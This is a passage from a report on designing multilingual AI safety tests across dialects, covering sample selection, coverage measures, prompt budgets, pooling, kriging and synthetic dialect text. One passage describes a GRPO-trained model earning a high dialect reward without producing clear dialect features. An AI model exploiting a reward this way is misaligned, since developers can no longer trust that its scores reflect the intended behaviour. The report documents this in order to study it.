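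A confirmed peak at even one border would disprove the claim that testing the endpoints is always enough. A steady slope would support that claim only for the model and border tested, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment elsewhere, including at a sharp dialect border and across a long, gradual transition.

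## Choosing test varieties and measuring coverage

Nobody can run an experiment like that at every dialect border, and most safety tests can include only ten or twenty varieties, so testers have to choose which ones will represent the rest. Linguists who compare the world's grammars face the same choice because they can't study thousands of languages in detail, and safety testers can borrow some of their methods.

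### Universe, frame and sample

*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2026) takes three terms from this work. The sampling universe is everything a conclusion is meant to apply to. The sampling frame is the list testers can choose from, and the sample is what they choose. For an Arabic safety test, the universe might be every form of Arabic that people type to a chatbot. The frame might be 25 city dialects that already have translated sentences, and the sample might be Rabat, Cairo and Beirut.

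A sampling frame, the list from which test varieties are chosen, can include every variety that linguists have described (a catalogue frame) or only those with suitable data (a corpus frame). Safety teams also need translators and graders, which shortens the list further. If the frame leaves out the variety spoken in a town between Tunis and Tripoli, the team can't select it, whatever selection method they use.

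How to sample languages depends on what the tester wants to know. Languages drawn at random may include several close relatives. A tester who wants to know how a model does in general can avoid this with a probability sample, which uses languages that are as independent of one another as possible. A variety sample is chosen to include unusual languages, so it suits a search for the worst cases.

Many researchers use whatever languages are easiest to get. The joint test by Vij and colleagues also used a convenience sample, but had a good reason, since it needed native speakers. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers that claimed to use a typologically diverse set of languages, meaning one with varied structures. The median paper used 11 languages. Many papers didn't justify the claim, four didn't name their languages, and one had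 chosen English, French and Spanish.

### Measuring grammatical distance

A sample of languages from different families isn't necessarily diverse, though choosing languages this way is popular. Languages from different families can have similar grammars, and a single family can contain languages as different as Dutch and Hindi. Ploeger and colleagues checked this with Grambank, a database that describes 2,467 varieties by 195 grammatical features, mostly yes-or-no questions such as whether a language has definite articles. For 32% of the languages, the closest match in the database belonged to another family.

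They therefore propose choosing languages by their features directly. After turning the remaining features into yes-or-no questions too, they calculate the distance between two languages as

distance = √((*d* ÷ *s*) × *m*)

where *d* is the total number of features, *s* is the number documented for both languages, and *m* is the number of those on which the two differ. Suppose there are 10 features, linguists have documented 8 of them for both languages, and the languages differ on 2. The distance is √(10 ÷ 8 × 2), or 1.58. With complete data and the same 2 differences, it would be 1.41. The formula scales the result up because it assumes that the undocumented features differ as often as the documented ones.

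That assumption becomes less reliable when most of the data is missing, so Ploeger and colleagues drop languages with more than 25% of their features undocumented. This makes statistical sense, but poorly documented languages are probably also the ones safety tests are most likely to have missed.

Grambank's questions are too coarse to distinguish neighbouring dialects. For example, the dialects of two Tunisian towns would get almost the same answers. But the selection methods need only a distance for each pair of varieties, so a tester could replace the grammatical distances with dialect distances calculated from word lists.

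### MaxSum and MaxMin

Ploeger and colleagues use two selection rules. MaxSum looks for the sample with the largest total distance between its members. MaxMin looks for the sample whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. Checking every possible sample would take far too long, so both methods build one up step by step:

1. Choose the language with the largest total distance from all the others in the frame.
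2. Add the language furthest from the first.
3. For MaxSum, add the language with the largest total distance from those already chosen. For MaxMin, add the one whose nearest chosen language is furthest away.
4. Repeat step 3 until the sample is large enough.

MaxSum may pick two unusual languages that resemble each other, as long as both are far from the rest. MaxMin avoids this.

The researchers then measured how diverse the samples were in four ways:

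- Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two languages in the sample.
- Feature value overlap is the average share of features on which two languages agree, so lower is better.
- Feature value inclusion is the share of all possible feature values that occur somewhere in the sample.
- Entropy measures how evenly the values are spread. If four of five languages have articles, the entropy for that feature is 0.72. If two of five do, it is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

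The 20 languages selected by MaxSum had a mean pairwise distance of 0.86, and the 20 selected by MaxMin had 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing languages at random from different families gave 0.75, and the 20 languages most common in papers that claim diversity gave 0.72.

They also checked whether a model's average score on a diverse sample of languages predicts its average across the whole collection. These tests measured ability, not safety. In the first three rows below, models sorted Bible verses in 1,506 languages into six topics, and the figures are percentages. In the last row, a model translated languages written in Latin script into English, and the figures are BLEU scores. A genus, such as the Germanic languages, is a smaller group than a family.

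| Model | Most commonly used | Random by genus | MaxSum | MaxMin | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 39.7 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R Large | 59.7 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Glot500-m | 54.6 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| NLLB-200 (translation) | 46.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 31.5 | 32.7 |

The sample of commonly used languages overstated XLM-R's average almost sixfold. This is strong evidence against convenience samples but weaker evidence for the two algorithms, because random draws from different genera came about as close to the true averages as MaxMin did. However, the random figures are averages over ten draws, and a single draw could land further from the true averages. The topic task was also so hard that the models' overall averages were below the 17% or so expected from random guessing, so the results mainly show how many languages in each sample the models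 could handle at all.

The language that would add the most diversity to a benchmark may be of little practical use. Ploeger and colleagues looked for that language for each of five existing benchmarks, and for three of them it was Tariana, which is spoken in a remote part of north-western Brazil. They suggest choosing only from languages that speakers need and annotators can work in, rather than adding Tariana everywhere.

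### Nine villages on a road

A diverse sample can still leave large gaps. In a hypothetical example, nine villages numbered 0 to 8 lie along a road, and their dialects differ in eight words. Village 0 uses the western form of all eight. Each village after it changes one more word to the eastern form, so village 8 uses only eastern forms. The distance between two villages is the number of words that differ, so villages 2 and 6 are 4 apart. The official list labels villages 0 to 4 Western and villages 5 to 8 Eastern.

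Someone who can test only two villages might choose 0 and 8, the purest examples of each label. This tests both labels, but village 4 is 4 steps from the nearest tested village. Choosing villages 2 and 6 also tests both labels, and it leaves no village more than 2 steps from a tested one.

This greatest distance is the covering radius:

covering radius = max over all varieties *v* in the frame of (distance from *v* to the nearest tested variety)

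*Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022) describes the covering radius equivalently as the smallest radius at which circles around the tested points cover the whole space. A good design makes this radius small. The table compares several choices of villages.

| Villages tested | Labels covered | Smallest distance between tests | Total distance between tests | Covering radius |
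|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2, 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 8 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 2 of 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 2 of 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

With two tests, MaxSum and MaxMin both choose the villages at the ends, 0 and 8, whose covering radius is twice that of villages 2 and 6. For the third test, MaxMin adds village 4. MaxSum scores every remaining village equally, because any village's distances to 0 and 8 add up to 8. It rates 0, 1 and 8 as highly as 0, 4 and 8, although the first set has two neighbouring villages and none in the middle. The square root in the Grambank formula would break this tie in favour of village 4, so the way a tester calculates distance can change the sample. None of these rules would choose 1, 4 and 7, the three villages that leave the smallest gaps.

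*Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) describes the same contrast in engineering. A maximin design spreads the test points as far apart as possible, while a minimax design keeps every other point in the space close to a test point. Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas (2021), in *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings*, explain that maximin designs must have points on the edge of the space, because otherwise the points could be spread further apart. Part of the area that an edge point covers lies outside the space and is wasted.

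MaxMin is still a reasonable shortcut because the best possible covering is very hard to calculate for a large frame. Choosing the furthest candidate at each step guarantees a covering radius at most twice the best achievable. Choosing villages 0 and 8 reaches that limit, with a radius of 4 when 2 was possible.

Testers who add villages one at a time may see no improvement from the second. The best single village is 4, and if it stays in the test, adding any one other village leaves the radius at 4, because one end of the road is still 4 steps away. Adding villages 1 and 7 together cuts the radius to 1. A team that expects to pay for three tests eventually should therefore plan all three at the start.

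Extreme varieties remain the better choice for a tester who expects a model to do worst on the most unusual ones, but they are poorly suited to finding a peak in unsafe answers between two varieties that pass. A test report should state whether the tester chose varieties for diversity or for coverage.

### Which design suits which question

Testing by label suits public accountability. One test per label can leave only small gaps if the tester picks a central variety for each, as with villages 2 and 6. But labels differ in size. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) combined existing data on 281 varieties and found that some sources label dialects by country, others by region or city. Giving every label one test would therefore put most of the tests in the areas that linguists had divided most finely.

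A design based on speaker numbers gives each variety a share of the prompts equal to its share of speakers. This is the natural way to estimate how often a typical user gets an unsafe answer, provided that speakers of all varieties use the chatbot equally. But a variety with 1% of the speakers would get 10 of 1,000 prompts. Even if the model handled all 10 safely, its true unsafe-response rate for that variety could be as high as 26%. Faisal and colleagues contrast this weighting by demand with weighting every language equally, and a tester could report both averages from the same results.

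Spacing test varieties evenly works best when nobody knows where a model will fail. The tester calculates the linguistic rather than geographic distances between all varieties in the frame, then chooses a sample with a small covering radius, so that every variety is close to a tested one. The drawback is that some tests will go to varieties with few speakers.

A line of sites across a border has a narrower purpose, which is to show whether safety changes gradually, jumps or peaks between two varieties. It provides little information about the country as a whole, so this design is better for research than for approving a model.

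Testers can also spread some sites evenly and add more near known borders, where a coarse grid could miss a narrow transition zone. But the extra tests near borders distort the average unless testers correct for them. Suppose 10% of speakers live in a transition zone that receives 60% of the prompts, and the model answers 20% of harmful requests unsafely there and 2% elsewhere. The raw average is 12.8%, but the average weighted by speakers is 3.8%.

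This design also depends on the model's behaviour changing at dialect borders. It may not, so keeping part of the even grid is a safeguard.

### How coverage measures can mislead

The number of language labels is easy to report but can overstate coverage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter with data in 46 languages. Its instructions for translating into Hindi require the Devanagari script and rule out romanised Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English written in Latin letters, so the label "Hindi" excludes a common way of typing the language. More labels also don't guarantee more variety. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) reports that XM3600, a benchmark in 36 languages, is much less diverse than some smaller ones.

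One could instead report the share of speakers whose variety is close to a tested one. With this measure, a tester can't claim wide coverage by testing ten languages that have few speakers. But a tester can score well while ignoring the middle of a dialect chain. If villages 0 and 8 have 43% of the speakers each and the other seven villages have 2% each, testing 0 and 8 puts 90% of speakers within one step of a tested variety. Testing 2 and 6 gives a smaller covering radius but puts only 12% of speakers within one step. The figure also depends on the cut-off for "close", so a tester should fix the cut-off before choosing the sample.

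Ploeger and colleagues use "feature value inclusion" for the share of feature values that appear at least once in a test. Villages 0 and 8 together use both forms of all eight words, so they score 100%. Villages 2 and 6 score 75% because both use the eastern form of two words and the western form of two others. Yet nobody in village 0 or 8 mixes western and eastern forms, while people in every village between them do. The measure also misses hybrid words if nobody has listed them as possible values.

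The covering radius reveals the gap in the middle of the road only if the frame includes villages there. Removing villages 3, 4 and 5 from the frame lowers the radius for tests in villages 0 and 8 from 4 to 2, even though the tests are the same. Nogales Gómez and colleagues give a limit on this error. The true radius is at most the measured radius plus the frame's covering radius, which is the greatest distance from any existing variety to the nearest one in the frame. Here, that is 2 + 2 = 4. A tester can't calculate the frame's radius without some information about the varieties the frame leaves out.

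A single outlying variety can also determine the covering radius. The effect is large when varieties differ in many independent ways. Zhigljavsky and Noonan give an example with 512 test points in a ten-dimensional space, where the covering radius is 2.12 but 99.9% of the space lies within 1.35 of a test point. They argue that demanding full coverage in such spaces is excessive. A tester could report both the maximum distance and the distance that covers 95% of varieties, and name the remaining 5% so readers can judge whether leaving them out is acceptable.

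A small radius is reassuring only if safety changes slowly with distance. If the unsafe-response rate can change by at most *L* percentage points per step, then

highest possible rate ≤ highest tested rate + *L* × covering radius

Suppose *L* is 2 and both tested villages have a rate of 4%. If the tests are in villages 0 and 8, the rate in village 4 could be as high as 12%. If they are in villages 2 and 6, no village could be above 8%, so a developer with a limit of 10% could approve the model. But nobody has measured *L* for any model and dialect chain, and a sudden jump at a border would make *L* very large.

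The distance may also omit the differences that cause failures. In *BanglaShield*, a filter trained on Bangla script lost about half its accuracy on the same prompts written in Latin letters. A distance based on pronunciation would be zero between the two versions, since they represent the same speech, so coverage measured by the covering radius would look perfect. Testers should therefore include spelling and script in the distance, or treat each script as a separate variety.

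A grid of varieties by types of harm shows gaps that the other measures miss. In the joint test by Vij and colleagues, for example, the cell for jailbreaks in Cantonese was empty. Across the field, most of the grid is empty. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten languages with the most resources had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, whereas 160 languages with few resources typically had one to three. Only about 25 dataset-language pairs concerned safety or toxicity, and almost all were in better-resourced languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that dedicated safety tests cover more languages, but the number of languages doesn't show which harms the tests included in each.

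Counting filled cells can mislead as well, because a cell with one prompt counts as much as one with 250. The list of harms used for the columns may also leave out local ones.

### More places or more prompts?

Each extra variety takes prompts away from the others unless the budget grows. To see what this costs, suppose that a model answers *n* harmful requests and none of the answers is unsafe. If its true unsafe-response rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance is

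upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that medical researchers use this formula when a small trial finds no side effects. With 300 prompts, the upper limit is 1.0%. If the tester divides the prompts evenly among ten sites, the limit for each site's 30 prompts is 9.5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of prompts, which gives 1% and 10%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups, using each subgroup's own sample size.

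To get an upper limit of 1% on the unsafe-response rate at every site, the tester would need about 300 prompts per site, or 3,000 in total. If only 300 prompts in total are split across ten sites and five types of harm, each combination gets six. Even if all six answers are safe, the unsafe-response rate for that combination could be as high as 39%.

The tester should still spread the 300 prompts across the ten sites. If every site returns only safe answers, the average unsafe rate across the sites is still below about 1%, so spreading the prompts loses precision about each site but not about the average. Spreading them also makes a local failure much easier to find. Suppose the model is unsafe 10% of the time at one site and never at the other nine. Thirty prompts at every site have a 96% chance of producing at least one unsafe answer. If the tester instead sends all 300 prompts to one site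 chosen at random, the chance is only 10%, because nine of the ten sites have no failure to find.

A first search for safety gaps works better with many sites and few prompts at each. Approving a model for a particular group of speakers requires many prompts in their variety.

The tester also has to decide whether to send each prompt more than once. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models with 5,694 prompts. For one model, 4,923 prompts caused no failure in five runs, but 790 of them caused at least one failure in a separate set of 150 runs. The overall failure rate still hardly changed. Repeated runs are mainly useful for finding which prompts can fail, so a tester who wants the average rate at a site should usually spend the money on new prompts instead of repeats.

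Sampling a few answers per prompt helps when the verdict on each prompt matters, such as when comparing translations of the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and that three answers raised this to 95%.

### Pooling results from neighbours

Testers can learn more from small samples by combining them. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. On one set of 50 English prompts, zero unsafe answers was still compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%, and the difference between English and Tagalog, 0 against 5, could plausibly be due to chance. But the five other languages together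 had 35 unsafe answers out of 375. If all six languages had the same unsafe rate, a split this extreme between English and the rest would occur only about once in 800 tests.

Adding the results together shows that answers in the five languages were on average less safe than those in English, but not which languages need attention. The labels on the answers also came from a small judge model, and no native speakers checked them.

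Partial pooling keeps an estimate for each place but moves it towards the results of similar places:

estimate = *w* × site's own rate + (1 − *w*) × neighbours' average

*w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)

*τ* is how much the true rates typically differ between neighbouring sites, and *σ* is the typical error from using a limited number of prompts. Suppose the neighbours average 5% unsafe answers, *τ* is 4 percentage points, and a site has 6 unsafe answers out of 30, or 20%. With 30 prompts, *σ* is also about 4 points, so *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 12.5%. If the site had 60 unsafe answers out of 300, *w* would be 0.91 and the estimate about 19%, because the neighbours' average has less effect when a site has more data. Kriging does something similar, but gives the nearest sites the most weight.

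Such methods work well in other kinds of AI evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that researchers often leave out very small groups or merge them into an "other" category. Its method uses information from the other groups to estimate results for each one, and was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that smoothing improves the estimates, but stresses that evaluators have to decide how much to smooth and then check the result.

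Pooling assumes that the places have something in common. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, assumes that related tasks share a distribution of success rates. For dialects, the equivalent assumption is that a model behaves similarly in neighbouring varieties, but a test for failures between labels is supposed to check whether that is true. In the example above, pooling reduced a real peak of 20% to an estimate of 12.5%. With a developer's limit of 15%, the model would have passed when it should have failed.

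A tester can check whether neighbouring sites are a useful guide to a site's rate of unsafe answers by leaving out one site at a time and predicting its rate from the others. This takes many sites, because a single comparison proves little. A site with a true rate of 5% could easily have anywhere from zero to four unsafe answers in 30. Testers should also publish each site's own count beside the pooled estimate, and send more prompts to any site where the two are far apart.

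## Finding regions that no test has reached

The Arabic safety tests described so far cover Morocco, Algeria and Egypt but leave out Tunisia and Libya. That gap is easy to see on a map, but testers need a more systematic way to find gaps that a map doesn't show, such as those between two age groups in Cairo or between two ways of spelling the same dialect.

### A search in six steps

1. Build a map of varieties, with a linguistic distance for each pair. A short word list from each place is enough for a first version.
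2. Place the existing tests on the map according to what their prompts contain. A test labelled Egyptian but written mostly in standard Arabic belongs near the standard.
3. Mark the varieties that are far from any test.
4. Predict how often the model will answer harmfully in each of them.
5. Choose one or more of these varieties and test them, with prompts by local writers.
6. Add the results to the map, update the predictions and return to step 3.

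The first step can be fairly cheap. *Sparse sampling* (Dobbie, Henderson and Stevens, 2008), a review of methods for monitoring streams, describes combining a cheap measurement at many sites with an expensive one at a few. A safety team could collect word lists in 200 towns and commission full sets of prompts in 15.

### Choosing the next site by uncertainty

Kriging, which predicts an untested place's score from nearby scores, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The kriging variance at an untested place is

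*σ*² = 2Σ *λ*ᵢ*γ*(*i*, 0) − ΣΣ *λ*ᵢ*λ*ⱼ*γ*(*i*, *j*)

As before, *λ* stands for the weights of the tested places, *γ* is the height of the variogram, and 0 marks the untested place.

Suppose a team has tested villages 0, 4 and 8 of the nine villages on a road from the earlier example. The fitted variogram is a straight line that rises by 2 per step, in squared percentage points. Village 6 is two steps from villages 4 and 8, which each get a weight of ½. The variance of its prediction is 2 × 4 − ½ × 8 = 4, so the typical error is 2 percentage points. Village 7 is only one step from a tested village, and its typical error is 1.7 points.

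The variance formula doesn't use the test scores. If village 8 had an unsafe-response rate of 40% instead of 9%, the variance at village 6 would be the same, unless the team used the new score to refit the variogram. A rule that always picks the most uncertain place therefore fills gaps in the map, whether or not failures are likely there. Dobbie and colleagues note that when the variogram is known, the best design for prediction is some kind of regular grid.

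Ignoring the scores lets the team choose ten sites at once and hire all the translators together, without waiting for the first results.

*G-optimal grid designs for kriging models* (2021) explains that in the simplest form of kriging, the variance is zero at a tested site and grows with distance from it. Zero variance is too optimistic for safety tests because a limited number of prompts leaves sampling error. With 30 prompts and a true unsafe-response rate of 5%, that error alone is about 4 points, twice the uncertainty calculated for village 6. The model needs an extra term for this error, and sometimes it is best to send more prompts to a site that already has a few.

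### Adding predicted risk

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a system from Google DeepMind, use a rule that takes risk into account. It considers only inputs for which

predicted failure + *β* × uncertainty ≥ limit

and then picks the most uncertain of these. A higher *β* lets in more inputs with low predictions. ProEval chooses individual prompts, but the same rule can choose villages.

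Suppose the unsafe-response rates in villages 0, 4 and 8 are 2%, 4% and 9%, the limit is 10%, and *β* is 2.

| Village | Predicted rate | Typical error | Prediction + 2 × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.7 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.0 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.7 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.7 | 8.7% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 2.0 | 10.5% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 1.7 | 11.2% |

Villages 2 and 6 tie if the team considers only uncertainty. Only villages 6 and 7 qualify under the risk rule, and the team tests village 6 because its prediction is less certain than village 7's.

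Now suppose the model answers 25% of harmful requests harmfully in village 3, perhaps because of a local word for a weapon, and behaves as predicted everywhere else. Under the risk rule, the team tests village 6 and then village 7, but stops before testing village 3 because no other village qualifies. Under the uncertainty rule, the team tests villages 2 and 6, then villages 1, 3, 5 and 7 in any order, so it finds the peak between the third and sixth extra test. If it can run only two extra tests, it misses the peak under this rule too.

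Both rules rely on a variogram fitted to villages at least four steps apart, so the data don't show how much neighbouring villages differ. Dobbie and colleagues point out that estimating this short-range variation requires some sites close together, and that kriging is most sensitive to errors in the variogram at short distances. A team should therefore put a few tests beside existing ones, even though they add little to coverage. It should also choose some sites at random, since that doesn't depend on the variogram being right.

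Once a test finds a failure, the team needs to know how far it extends. Dobbie and colleagues describe adaptive sampling, in which researchers add the neighbours of any site whose result exceeds a threshold, and repeat this with the added sites until no new site exceeds it. Some researchers have found that their samples became unmanageably large, so the team should set a maximum sample size in advance.

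Choosing sites because they are expected to fail also makes the raw average too high and can distort the fitted variogram. *Correcting spatial Gaussian process parameter and prediction variance estimation under informative sampling* (2021) proposes three ways to estimate how the choice of sites affects the uncertainty of predictions. A simpler precaution is to calculate the average from only the randomly chosen sites.

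### How good are the risk predictions?

ProEval found failures two to five times as often as other methods that use a language model to write test questions. But those experiments covered reasoning and mathematics, so they don't show that the method finds unsafe answers in dialects.

Its predictions use other models' results, on the assumption that models tend to fail on the same inputs. Using dissimilar models raised the error in the estimated failure rate by up to 100 times. The assumption may not hold across dialects, since ALLaM was slightly safer in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic, while Karnak was less safe.

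An untested dialect is most like ProEval's hardest setting, a new benchmark on which no model has been tested. In that setting, one version of the method estimated the failure rate better than random sampling on six of nine benchmarks and worse on three, including one on the safety of conversations. Predictions for a held-out language, like those of Zhang and colleagues, may help a team choose prompts but can't establish the language's overall failure rate. So in a first search, a team should probably give more weight to covering untested regions than to predicted risk.

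### Artificial dialects at a chosen distance

Hiring writers in every promising village is expensive, so a team might first generate text that resembles the missing varieties. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) create artificial relatives of a language by changing its sounds, suffixes and words. Their subtitle, "A Systematik Invesdigatiom uv Cross-lingual Generalization", includes words altered in this way.

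Each type of change has a parameter, *θ*, the probability that a given unit changes. When a suffix changes, it changes throughout the text, as it would in a real dialect. Researchers can also estimate *θ* for a real dialect from a word list, which lets them plot real and artificial dialects on the same axes. If 30 of 50 function words (words like "the", "of" and "with") differ from the standard, *θ* for function words is 0.6.

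They tested the language model BLOOMZ-7B1 on translation and two comprehension tasks. On average, performance fell roughly linearly as they increased each setting, and results for real dialects followed the expected trends. On the comprehension tasks, however, the model could score quite differently on two artificial dialects with the same settings, depending on which words had changed. A tester should therefore generate several artificial dialects at each distance and average the results.

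In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the method to train translation models for dialects absent from the training data. They altered 100,000 sentences in one major language from each of six groups, such as Italian for the Romance languages. In one version, each sound in a given context had a 5% chance of changing, each suffix 30% and each function word 50%. The Italian *accetta con riluttanza* ("accepts reluctantly") became *acceddu gen riluttanza*. In another version, they generated artificial dialects at ten distances from the standard.

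They then tested translation into English from 49 real languages and dialects. The table shows BLEU scores for one of the two models, M2M-100, on the languages and dialects it had originally translated poorly. The last column shows the gains from the fixed-distance version.

| Group | Original score | Gain from random changes | Gain from DialUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 9.6 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Indic | 12.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
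| French-related creoles | 5.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Turkic | 5.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Austronesian | 10.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 20.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Random changes to letters and words hardly helped, so the linguistic rules seem to reflect how dialects actually differ. Gains also appeared largest for languages moderately distant from the major one, although differences between the groups could explain this.

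The small gain for Arabic matters most for a test between Tunis and Tripoli. Arabic spelling hides many differences in pronunciation, so written dialects differ mainly in vocabulary, grammar and style. DialUp doesn't change sentence structure and can't switch scripts, so it can't produce Arabic in Latin letters. The test sentences may also have limited the gain, because their average dialectness was only 0.28.

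None of these results concern safety, but a safety team could use the dials to turn 500 harmful requests into artificial dialects at ten distances from the standard. It could then check whether the unsafe-response rate rises and then falls with distance, as the formula for understanding and refusal predicts. Random letter changes would be a useful control. If they produced the same pattern, the model would be reacting to unfamiliar text in general rather than to anything like a dialect.

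However, the artificial dialects spread out from the standard and don't lie between two chosen dialects. To approximate a midpoint, the team could combine words from the Tunis and Tripoli translations of the same text. That would imitate a mixed dialect but wouldn't produce fudged forms or hybrid words.

### Rewriting English with documented features

*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses eWAVE, a linguistic atlas that records 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a guideline on how to check whether a sentence can take the feature and, if so, how to apply it. A second language model rewrote the sentences one feature at a time, and a third rejected any change that altered the meaning. *Trans-EnV* converts six standard benchmarks into 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English.

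They chose the dialects by clustering the 77 varieties into five groups based on their features, then keeping the groups that contained well-known dialects, partly to exclude creoles. The final list includes the English of Tristan da Cunha, an island with a few hundred inhabitants, but not Indian or Nigerian English, which have many millions of speakers, so clustering can create gaps in coverage as well as reveal them.

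The seven models mostly did worse on the rewritten questions, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the benchmark. On grade-school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 96.1% in standard American English to an average of 94.0% across the dialects. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it fell from 91.1% to an average of 79.4%, and to 68.3% in Newfoundland English. Scores tended to fall more for dialects further from standard American English.

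Some of the loss probably comes from questions that were damaged in the rewriting. WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so guessing should give about 50%. Yet in basic learner English, all seven models averaged below that, between 38.5% and 47.3%. A model that only found the English difficult should still do about as well as chance. Dialects further from the standard may also have received more edits, each of which could spoil a question.

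The test can also be too easy. On ARC, a set of science questions, the rewriting left about 30% of the dialect questions unchanged, often because they were short. In a safety test, unchanged requests would make the results for a dialect look closer to those for standard English than they really are.

### Does generated dialect resemble the real thing?

Three people with academic-level English judged 88% of a sample of Trans-EnV rewrites valid, but they checked only whether the software had followed the guidelines and kept the meaning. One rewrite turned "fish" into "fishs", which could have met those criteria even though few people would use that spelling in any dialect.

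Adding more features may not help. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first fine-tuned the models on answers that rule-based software had converted into dialect. They then tried three more training methods, one of which, GRPO, rewarded a model for scoring high on a dialect-feature classifier. Two annotators per variety compared answers from the Llama version without knowing which method had produced them. The percentages from these comparisons leave out ties.

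| Judged more dialectal | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect fine-tuning, compared with standard training | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning plus GRPO, compared with fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Dialect fine-tuning clearly worked for two of the three varieties. GRPO raised the feature score more than the other methods, but the annotators saw no consistent improvement. When they chose which of the three methods produced the most dialectal output, GRPO didn't come first for any variety. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few annotators and only one model.

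The scoring formula may explain part of this result. The dialect part of the reward was

score = log(1 + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is the classifier's probability that the text contains a particular feature. For Indian English, there were 38 features. A text with a 10% probability for every feature scores log(4.8) = 1.57, while one with three unmistakable features and no trace of the others scores log(4) = 1.39. A model could therefore earn a high reward without using any clear dialect feature. A separate analysis of the Llama and Qwen models found that GRPO's answers had the fewest visible dialect markers.

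A team that generates dialect text from a list of features should not use the same list to check how realistic the text is. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports that tying the measure to how the text was generated inflates the result.

Unnatural text can still be useful for testing a model. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that artificial changes to German, Italian and Arabic text broadly reproduced the way real dialect spellings alter how a model splits words into pieces. If a model gives harmful answers to generated dialect, that is a good reason to test it with real speakers of similar dialects. Safe answers are weaker evidence, because the generated text may lack the words that lead to harmful answers.

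### What native speakers can repair

In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists to check the eWAVE features before using them. The linguists agreed with the atlas on how common a feature is only 34% of the time. They corrected rules that produced *y'all* where speakers say *youse*, and one example that taught the model to delete words like "yesterday". They also added vocabulary and spelling, which eWAVE doesn't cover, so "linen closet" became "hot press" in Irish English. Other native speakers preferred the resulting dialogues to Trans-EnV's in about 99% of comparisons.

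The linguists could correct the features they were shown, but their lists were incomplete, and the gaps were filled by a language model, which wrongly gave *aubergine* as the Australian word for "eggplant". A preference for this text over Trans-EnV's also doesn't show that it matches what people type.

Native speakers may also reject genuine dialect from another area. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 76 Bavarian speakers rated sentences from 0 to 3 on how dialectal they were and on whether the raters would say something like that themselves. GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 1.1 for dialectness and 1.4 for personal use. A hand-translated sentence got 2.5 for dialectness but only 1.8 for personal use. This was just one sentence, but some raters may have recognised it as Bavarian without finding it natural in their own area.

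The problem is worse for a variety between two labels, because the team may not know whom to ask. Speakers from Tunis and Tripoli could both call a sentence foreign even though it is normal in a town between the two cities. People who live there need to check any generated midpoint, and once the team has found them, it should also ask them to write prompts.

### Looking for varieties in real messages

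The messages people already send to a chatbot may include varieties that no linguist has mapped. A developer could give each message a position based on its style, as IDIOLEX does, and look for clusters with no test prompt nearby. The developer should count the people in each cluster rather than the messages, so that one frequent user isn't mistaken for a dialect, and check that the cluster recurs in different samples. Even then, the people in a cluster may share an age or a hobby instead of a home region, and only speakers can tell which.

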